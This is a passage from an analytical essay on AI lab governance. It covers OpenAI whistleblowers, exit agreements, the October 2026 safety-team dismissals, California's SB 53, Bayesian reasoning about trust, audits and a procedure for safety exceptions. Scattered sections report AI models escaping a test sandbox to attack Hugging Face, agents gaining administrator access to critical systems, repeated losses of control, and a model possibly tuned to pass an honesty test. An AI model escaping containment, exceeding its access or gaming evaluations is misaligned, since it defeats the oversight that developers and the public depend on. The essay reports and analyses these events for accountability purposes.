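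Witnesses can also encourage each other to speak once one of them has. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, after which several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. This effect makes the first report unusually valuable, but it doesn't help if everyone is waiting for someone else to report first.

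### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can report a senior breach without risking dismissal, but until 2024 OpenAI had another way to discourage them from speaking. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and had threatened them with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

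*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former staff from their non-disparagement promises unless the promises were mutual. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel it. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but a chief executive is still responsible for his company's threats to former staff.

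The secrecy clause probably did as much damage as the threat of losing equity. When people leave a company quietly, those who stay tend to assume that the leavers had no serious complaints. Colleagues couldn't know that some leavers had to stay silent to keep their equity, so they may have thought their own worries were unusual.

OpenAI's retreat left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its board's Safety and Security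 Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). This reply addressed only part of the complaint, because a hotline helps an employee reach the company, and the signatories also wanted to be able to warn people outside it.

Confidentiality rules have legitimate uses, so disputes about them are hard to judge. OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner says he was dismissed partly because he had written a memo about poor security and shared it with directors. *OpenAI #8*, from the blog thezvi, summarises his account and warns that it is only one side of the story. OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

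### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security protocols, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the report. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report, according to a summary attached to The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026).

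Reporters saw the emails, so there is good evidence that employees gave a warning. It is less clear that the extra monitoring they wanted would have prevented the attack. Executives apparently read the warning, weighed it against a release date and chose the release date, although the headlines say OpenAI "ignored" the employees. Choosing the date over the warning is arguably worse than ignoring the warning, which could have been an oversight. The decision was also a leadership exemption if a rule required more monitoring for these tests, but OpenAI's framework leaves that open.

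These two employees got through all five steps, and the report doesn't suggest that anyone punished them for it, so their case illustrates futility rather than fear. They later spoke to the newspaper without permission. This roughly fits Cakir and colleagues' description of external whistleblowing as something people turn to when internal responses frustrate them. Executives who dislike leaks therefore have a selfish reason to take internal warnings seriously.

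### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

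Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them. Korbak says the company told him orally, never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates, Wang says she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

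Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In a joint letter of 8 October, the three fired researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press.

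OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the individual violations or link the dismissals to METR.

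Both sides have reasons to leave things out. The researchers and OpenAI have reputations to protect, and OpenAI may also have a lawsuit to consider. Wang accepts that she opened the email but disputes how much it mattered. The dispute over Korbak and Balesni is about whether they shared more than their jobs allowed. Written instructions for dealing with METR and METR's record of what Korbak sent it would help settle this.

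Koch sees a contradiction in the timing. On 12 September Altman called giving outside evaluators employee-like access "a great idea", and OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on outside evaluation two days before the dismissals. The timing looks bad, but a company can sincerely want an evaluator to have wide access and still object to one employee deciding what that evaluator sees.

The dismissals may discourage reports even if OpenAI was right about all three people. Staff who don't know which act broke the rules will tend to avoid anything like it, including permitted conversations with evaluators. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI may have good privacy reasons for not discussing individuals, but it could still tell staff exactly what they may share with an evaluator. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a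 slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in late October to protect whistleblowers.

Some researchers have less to fear than this suggests. Curi reports that the most sought-after ones have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and great leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group after some researchers openly criticised the group. But unlike most public arguments about policy, a report about a bypassed review usually requires someone to reveal a confidential fact. A program manager is also easier to replace than a star scientist and may be just as likely to see the breach.

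### Whether OpenAI enforced its rules selectively

Showing that OpenAI enforced its rules selectively against these three would require evidence of three things.

| What someone would have to show | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The same rule covered the researchers and a senior person | OpenAI refers to policies on sensitive information but hasn't said which provisions the three broke |
| A senior person did something comparable, such as sharing similar material with an outsider without clearance, or opening a colleague's email through leftover access | None reported |
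| The company knew and responded more lightly | None reported |

No public evidence meets this test, so nobody outside OpenAI can responsibly assert that the company enforced its rules selectively. This doesn't clear OpenAI, because the relevant evidence would be in disciplinary files and access logs that outsiders can't see.

OpenAI's treatment of Altman and the researchers is not evidence that it enforced an information policy selectively. It dismissed the researchers over a "breach of trust", and in 2023 its directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. But misinforming directors about a safety review and mishandling confidential information would break different rules. The directors also dismissed Altman, so the response to him was not light at first. The comparison does support a broader complaint that a chief executive can recover from a loss of trust that would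 end a researcher's career at the company, which may be unfair.

Retaliation is a separate accusation and needs a different comparison. An investigator would look for colleagues of similar rank who had shared similar material but hadn't challenged management. If OpenAI only warned those colleagues, it would seem more likely that it dismissed Korbak and Balesni because of the concerns they had raised. If it dismissed the colleagues too, retaliation would seem less likely, although the rule might still be too strict.

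### Whom California protects

California has long protected employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency or a superior. That protection did little for the people who signed the 2024 letter because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the risks they feared weren't illegal. SB 53 added protection for "covered employees", who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a rule. The law also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports, so a developer could not lawfully use an agreement like OpenAI's old one to stop a covered employee from reporting such a danger to the attorney general.

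The table assumes that a covered employee has reasonable grounds to accuse her chief executive of something the law covers. Her choice of channel affects both her legal protection and the chief executive's influence.

| Whom she tells | Could the chief executive influence the response? | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, because the manager ultimately works for him | Yes |
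| The company's anonymous channel | Probably, if his subordinates run it | Yes |
| An independent director | Less easily | Probably, if the director counts as having authority over her |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Not directly | Yes |
| METR or another private evaluator | Yes, because the company controls its access | Not by name |
| A journalist | Not directly | No |

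Reports to evaluators are not protected, which is awkward because evaluators may understand a technical breach better than anyone in the attorney general's office. Even if a court found that Korbak was a covered employee, his messages to METR might not count as protected reports.

SB 53 also leaves out many potential witnesses. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who maintains training hardware might see the executive's laptop but not qualify because she doesn't count as responsible for safety incidents. She would have to rely on the older law and argue that the copy violated a security commitment that SB 53 obliges the company to keep. Contractors are in an even weaker position.

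The danger must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Rosie Campbell didn't think the model in Microsoft's Indian test posed a huge risk, so a similar report today might not meet this requirement. Sayidali and colleagues cite another case that probably doesn't meet it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company says her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal and accuses her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

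Where SB 53 does apply, it makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her, because the employer holds most of the records. But she can use it only after she has lost her job and sued, so it will reassure few people who are deciding whether to report a breach.

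### The labs' own reporting policies

OpenAI tells employees in its Preparedness Framework to report possible violations through its Raising Concerns Policy, which it published in October 2024. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that, of seven AI developers, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, even though it published the policy after the scandal over its exit agreements. If a company doesn't publish its policy, employees can presumably still read it, but outsiders can't check whether it covers the chief executive.

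In version 2.2 of its policy (2025), Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report noncompliance. It also ruled out non-disparagement clauses that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. The current version gives staff no separate route for reporting the chief executive, so such a report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who works closely with him.

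SB 53 now requires all large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it may withhold a report from any of them accused in it. This partly guards against a repeat of Watkins's experience. But the law doesn't require someone independent of the chief executive to run the channel or investigate the complaint, so his subordinates could still do both.

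Anonymity is also hard to guarantee when only five people saw the breach. A report that describes a particular meeting may identify its author to everyone who was there. The *New York Times* reported that security researchers had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, so a cautious employee might not trust the technology to keep a report anonymous.

The best channel depends partly on how quickly someone needs to act. A thief could take the executive's laptop tonight, so the engineer should tell the security team at once, even though the team may guess who reported the executive. If a chief executive has skipped a review for a launch still weeks away, a covered employee has time to get advice and write to an independent director. If the director does nothing, the employee can still go to the attorney general before the release.

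## How far outsiders should trust the commitment

An engineer can check whether her lab follows its safety rules by asking a colleague or noticing that a review never took place, but customers and investors can't, and a regulator usually has to know what to ask for. These outsiders learn that leaders were exempted only if someone reports it, a court compels testimony or the company discloses it. They have to guess how the lab makes its other decisions from the few exemptions they know about.

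Outsiders also need to predict whether the lab will follow its rules the next time doing so would put it at a disadvantage. They can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much one exemption should change that prediction.

### How much one exemption should matter

Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a lab keeps its safety rules even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. She then learns that its chief executive concealed a bypass of those rules. She guesses that, over a few years, half of labs that don't keep their rules would have such an episode, compared with a tenth of labs that do.

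In a hypothetical group of 100 labs like this one, 80 keep their rules, but 8 of those still have a concealed bypass. Of the 20 that don't keep their rules, 10 have one. Only 8 of the 18 labs with a concealed bypass keep their rules, so an outsider who discovers one should lower her confidence that the lab keeps its rules from 80% to 44%.

A disclosed waiver should matter much less. Suppose 30% of labs that keep their rules disclose one, as do 40% of labs that don't. Then 24 of the labs that disclose a waiver keep their rules and 8 don't, so her confidence falls only to 75%.

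These figures are invented, and nobody has a large enough sample of AI labs to estimate the real ones, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter. She starts with odds of 4 to 1 in the lab's favour and divides them by how many times more likely the event is at a lab that doesn't keep its rules than at one that does. Dividing by five gives 0.8 to 1, or 44%. How common concealed bypasses are overall doesn't change the result if the ratio stays the same.

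| How much likelier the event is at a lab that doesn't keep its rules | Confidence if she starts at 50% | If she starts at 80% | If she starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1⅓ times (the disclosed waiver) | 43% | 75% | 93% |
| 2 times | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| 5 times (the concealed bypass) | 17% | 44% | 79% |
| 10 times | 9% | 29% | 66% |

Two reasonable people can therefore read the same testimony about Sam Altman and reach very different conclusions. One may choose a ratio of two because they think busy chief executives at conscientious companies often get the status of a review wrong, while another may choose ten because they think such companies hardly ever mislead their directors.

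Disclosing a waiver could increase trust in a lab. A lab that doesn't care about its rules has little reason to go through a waiver procedure when it could just skip the required step. If 40% of labs that keep their rules disclose waivers and only 20% of the others do, an outsider who was 80% confident that a lab keeps its rules should become 89% confident after it discloses one.

The example also assumes that outsiders are equally likely to learn of a concealed bypass at either kind of lab. That is doubtful, because staff at a conscientious lab are probably more willing to report one. Suppose outsiders learn of 30% of concealed bypasses at labs that keep their rules, but only 10% at labs that don't. The ratio for a bypass they hear about then falls from five to about 1.7, and her confidence falls only to 71%. This is a reason not to judge companies too harshly when they publish their own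 lapses, as Anthropic has done.

Most reports are also uncertain. If she knew that no concealed bypass had occurred, her confidence would be 88%, since 72 of the 82 labs without one keep their rules. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the reported bypass happened, her confidence should be the weighted average of 44% and 88%, or about 57%.

### When a lab discloses nothing

Not hearing of a bypass is much weaker evidence that a lab keeps its rules than knowing there was none. Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a lab keeps its rules, and only one concealed bypass in ten comes to light. If she would hear nothing about 99% of labs that keep their rules and 95% of labs that don't, silence should raise her confidence only to 81%. If nine in ten came to light, silence would raise it to 87%. By bringing more bypasses to light, a disclosure rule makes a clean record better evidence, which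 should appeal to labs that expect to have one.

In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had avoided such failures. Within days, Meta disclosed a similar breakout, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Anyone who had taken Meta's silence as a sign of good containment would have had to reconsider.

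Even a company that discloses some incidents may not disclose most of them. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The alleged incidents were containment failures, not leadership exemptions, but a skipped review is harder for outsiders to detect than an escaped model, which leaves traces on other people's computers, because it usually leaves no trace outside the company.

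### What California makes developers publish

SB 53 gives outsiders something to check. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model and how their internal governance ensures that they follow their own process. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law also bars developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about their compliance, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

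If a chief executive publicly announced that a model had passed a required review that it had actually skipped, the company could face one penalty for breaching its framework and another for the false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025).

The false-statement rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. In a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo, outsiders would need the lawyers' account to tell whether the exemption applied. The wording doesn't limit the rule to public statements, but a court might well decide that what an executive tells his own directors is not a statement by the company.

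The publication deadline is another weakness. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it could in principle rewrite a rule and release a model under the new version weeks before outsiders see the change.

Outsiders see even less of what happens before release. Developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Earlier drafts of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public and set the maximum penalty at $10 million instead of $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state must also withhold incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027 it will produce an annual report on incidents, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so readers won't learn which companies had incidents.

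The duty to report incidents is narrow too. With one exception, an incident counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face. That reading is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the exception also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Politico* also reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules.

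### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sorts the dangers of its models into four categories (cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and describes risk tiers from one to three. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety documentation for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

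OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project answered that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

The complaint about missing tiers is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and never clearly promises to publish a tier for each model. The complaint about loss of control is stronger. In the same document, OpenAI says that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such harms are, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. It should therefore have published some account of its estimates for Astra, unless it never made them,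 in which case it doesn't seem to have followed its framework.

The allegation against OpenAI is plausible but unproved. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in tests, the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to circumvent controls or take other destructive actions. A regulator might accept this as details of a loss-of-control assessment, although it only compares the two models' behavior and doesn't estimate the chance of a disaster.

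It also doesn't identify any executive who decided to leave the assessment out. A lab that means to keep its rules could leave the same gap through careless drafting, so an outsider might judge the episode perhaps twice as likely at a lab that doesn't keep them. That alone would lower her confidence from 80% to 67%.

This was the Midas Project's second such allegation that year. When it complained in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it could not confirm or deny any investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI argued in its defence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this. Outsiders will find it very hard to check a rule if only the developer can measure what triggers it, and then only roughly.

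xAI's limit on lying was much easier to check, because it named a public test and a number. After releasing a model that far exceeded the 50% limit, xAI released another, Grok 4.1 Thinking, that scored 49%, according to Gallagher. Outsiders could see that the second model complied, but not whether xAI had made it more honest in general or only tuned it to pass.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over the Hugging Face attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition claims can be based on breaches of other statutes. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under close monitoring in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

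An OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the leading labs have recognised, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep sharing information with the state. His first point is fair about the escapes, since Anthropic and Meta had them too, but it is not an answer to the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies.

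The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to learn what happened. The case could still reveal a lot, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over the policies and the records of who approved the tests.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

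Three months before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. In a letter to the state a year earlier, however, OpenAI (2025) had asked readers to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had burdened California's aerospace industry.

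OpenAI's request for more regulation from California is some evidence that it means to keep such rules, because legal duties are harder to abandon than voluntary ones. But a company that didn't mean to keep them could have made the same request to repair its reputation. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the new rules could hold back smaller competitors that can't absorb the cost. OpenAI had already started paying for stronger safeguards, so a law that made rivals pay too would have been in its interest whether or not it meant to comply.

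The proposed definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but probably not an attack in which, according to the state, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. As Constantin and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe it, the request also includes nothing that would let outsiders know when an executive skips a review.

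OpenAI went further in September by endorsing four California bills that were awaiting the governor's decision. One would require independent risk assessments, and another would set standards for AI auditors (Nair, 2026, *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*). The endorsements are better evidence of good faith than the August request, because an independent assessor could catch OpenAI breaking its own rules.

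### Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so a breach could cost far more than in California.

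Most of the information goes to regulators, though. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign, developers give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. The public gets a summary at most. OpenAI, for example, describes its governance document as the public summary of a longer framework. Outsiders in Europe therefore have to trust the AI Office to notice if a company departs from a framework they can't read.

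New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. None of the three laws specifically requires a company to tell the public that its chief executive has received a waiver from a safety rule.

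### Scorecards

Independent graders read some of the safety frameworks that most outsiders have no time to read. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what a company has promised, so a lab could raise its score by publishing a strict rule that its leaders then ignore.

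The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. A panel of experts grades nine companies in six areas, and the institute hopes the grades will put "reputational pressure" on them. The table compares three companies' summer scores, out of 4, using the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
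|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

All three scores rose in a year when, according to the panel, all three companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". A company can improve its testing while making weaker promises, so someone who wants to know whether a lab will stop when it has much to lose by stopping should look at the panel's comments rather than the overall grade.

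Graders also depend on what companies choose to show them. For the December 2025 edition, they used public material and survey answers from only five of the eight companies (Fortune, 2025). In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its broad testing and its work with outside testers. Later that month, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped during one of its own tests and attacked Hugging Face. The panel may have been right about the range of OpenAI's tests, but it could not see how safely the company ran them.

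Evaluators with inside access can tell outsiders more than a grade can, because they may find evidence that contradicts what a company has published. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, with access to material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. The review covered only that risk, and did not examine whether Anthropic's leaders follow the company's procedures.

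### What the public thinks

Most people surveyed don't trust AI companies much. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and about 1,000 AI experts that autumn. It found that 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Bentley University and Gallup asked a similar question and found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2025, up from 21% in 2023.

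In those two years OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour and the press exposed the company's exit agreements, yet trust rose. The rise is weak evidence about the scandals' effect, because the question was about businesses in general and many respondents were probably thinking of banks and employers. Growing familiarity with AI may also have outweighed any damage from the scandals.

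A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 82% of American voters did not trust executives to regulate AI themselves. But the poll came before Altman's dismissal, and people may distrust executives because of their incentives without having heard of any misconduct.

No published study seems to isolate how leaders' conduct affects trust in AI companies. The nearest evidence is from politics: confidence in the government fell in England after the Cummings affair. A researcher could test the effect by describing the same skipped review at the same lab to different people, randomly varying whether the chief executive or a junior manager skipped it and whether the company disclosed it. This would measure only public trust, which could be misplaced, since a lab with a likeable chief executive might keep that trust while ignoring its rules.

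### Judging audits and outcomes instead

Some people will think outsiders should ignore executives' character and look at outcomes and audits. Airline passengers rely on accident records and inspections rather than the chief executive's honesty, and an honest executive can still run a dangerous company. Stories about leaders also reach the public unevenly, often through rivals' lawyers, and readers tend to judge the stories partly by whether they like the leader.

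A lab's record of avoiding disasters is weak evidence that it is careful, because disasters are rare. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year and a careless one has a 5% chance. The chance of five years without a disaster is 95% for the careful lab and 77% for the careless one. An outsider who was 80% confident that a lab was careful should therefore be only 83% confident after five clean years. Airlines' accident records are informative because airlines make so many flights, while AI developers release only a few major models a year. Outsiders could learn more from smaller incidents, which are more frequent, if companies had to disclose them.

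Audits are more promising, and one good audit could outweigh a good deal of testimony about a chief executive. Suppose a lab that keeps its rules skips 1% of required reviews and a lab that doesn't skips 10%. If an auditor picked 20 required reviews at random, the chance that all of them took place would be 82% at the first lab but only 12% at the second. An outsider whose confidence that a lab keeps its rules had fallen to 44% after a concealed bypass could raise it to 84% after such a clean audit, slightly above its level before the bypass.

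Such audits mostly don't exist yet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's own proposals for regulation rely on third-party audits, but nobody has yet developed the evaluation methods or a body of certified assessors, and doing so will take years. Auditors also need a complete list of the reviews that should have happened. Altman allegedly told Mira Murati that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review. If an executive can make that decision, the model may be left off the list, and the audit would then find nothing wrong.

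For that reason, even outsiders who don't care about leaders' character can't ignore what leaders do. If an executive skips a review and tells the auditor, the lab's other records are as reliable as before. But if an executive has misled his own directors about a review, outsiders have reason to doubt any record he controls. They should give less weight to a clean audit unless the auditor built the list of models from something the executive couldn't easily change, such as the computer logs that show when each model first ran.

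## Granting exceptions and repairing a breach

An auditor who finds that a lab released a model without a required review must also check whether anyone had permission to skip it. If the lab has no procedure for giving permission, every departure from its rules is unauthorized, even when it is sensible. A lab therefore needs a procedure for granting exceptions and a plan for responding when a leader takes one without asking.

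### When an exception is justified

Emergencies are the clearest case for an exception. American nuclear regulations let a power plant's staff depart from the terms of its licence if they must act immediately to protect the public and see no adequate way to do so within the rules. A licensed senior operator has to approve the departure first, and the plant must tell the regulator within an hour.

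This rule is useful because it requires a departure to protect the public, as the licence does. An engineer at an AI developer who moves model weights off a hacked server without the usual sign-off would meet that condition. A chief executive who wants to launch early to beat a competitor would not meet it unless he can show that launching early protects the public.

Some safety work also needs models without safeguards, such as hacking tests and research in which a lab trains a model to deceive to check whether its methods catch the deception. Labs can foresee such work, so the rule itself should permit it, as with copying weights to investigate an intrusion.

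Finally, a rule can turn out to be wrong. For example, if a required test contains an error that makes every model fail, the lab can grant an exception until it publicly amends the rule. If ten of the last twelve exception requests were made for the same reason, the lab should have amended the rule already.

One could argue for allowing no exceptions, because people ask for them under pressure, when their judgement is at its worst, and almost any deadline can look like an emergency to the person who has to meet it. This argument is convincing for steps that nothing can replace. A lab can make up for a late test by limiting who uses the model, but it can't get a model's weights back after publishing them, so it shouldn't waive the tests that come before publication.

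### The procedure

For everything else, seven steps would keep an exception from turning into a bypass.

1. Write down the reason before skipping anything. The request should name the rule, the step and the harm that waiting would cause. Otherwise people reconstruct the reason later, and a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo depends on what each of them remembers. Half a page takes perhaps an hour, but opposing lawyers may be able to demand it, which is one reason an executive might prefer a conversation.
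2. Get approval from someone who neither benefits from the exception nor reports to the person who wants it. This stops leaders from approving their own requests or leaning on a subordinate. No employee qualifies if the request comes from the chief executive, so an independent director has to decide. Finding one could take a day unless the directors keep a rota, and she will probably need technical advice from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive's favourite product.
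3. Set a date when the exception ends. In 1985 NASA made damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets a formal reason not to launch. The manager who had imposed this constraint then waived it for six flights in a row. On the next flight, in January 1986, a seal failed and destroyed the shuttle Challenger, killing its crew of seven. An end date forces someone to look again, at the price of interrupting long projects for renewals.
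4. Replace the protection that the skipped step provided. If testers switch off a model's refusals, they need a properly isolated network and a person watching who can stop the test. Without this step, permission to drop one safeguard easily becomes permission to drop several. It is often the slowest and most expensive step, and if the replacement costs as much as complying, the lab should simply comply.
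5. Enter the exception in a record that safety staff can read. An engineer who hears that the lawyers have cleared a model can then look it up, without Mira Murati's seniority or her knowledge of whom to ask. Staff can also see whether executives get exceptions that engineers don't. The cost is secrecy, because more people learn about unreleased products and weakened defences. The lab can hide technical details and still show who asked, who approved, which rule it was and when the exception ends.
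6. Tell the board within a few days. The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that senior managers had not known about the six waivers when they reviewed the shuttle's readiness to launch. The person who keeps the record should send the notice, since an executive may describe his own exception generously. Directors will spend time on minor cases, and each extra reader makes a leak a little more likely.
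7. Publish it later, on a date that the approver sets at the start. Outsiders otherwise can't tell a waiver from a bypass. Publishing too early could tell attackers about a weakness that the lab hasn't fixed, and publishing at all may invite a lawsuit.

Labs will probably resist publication most. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave, after confirming one that involved a German wiki. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the European code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but none for an event of this kind. American companies disclose ethics waivers for their chief executives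 within four business days. Disclosing a safety exception might reasonably take a few months, provided that the executive who received the exception can't keep extending the delay.

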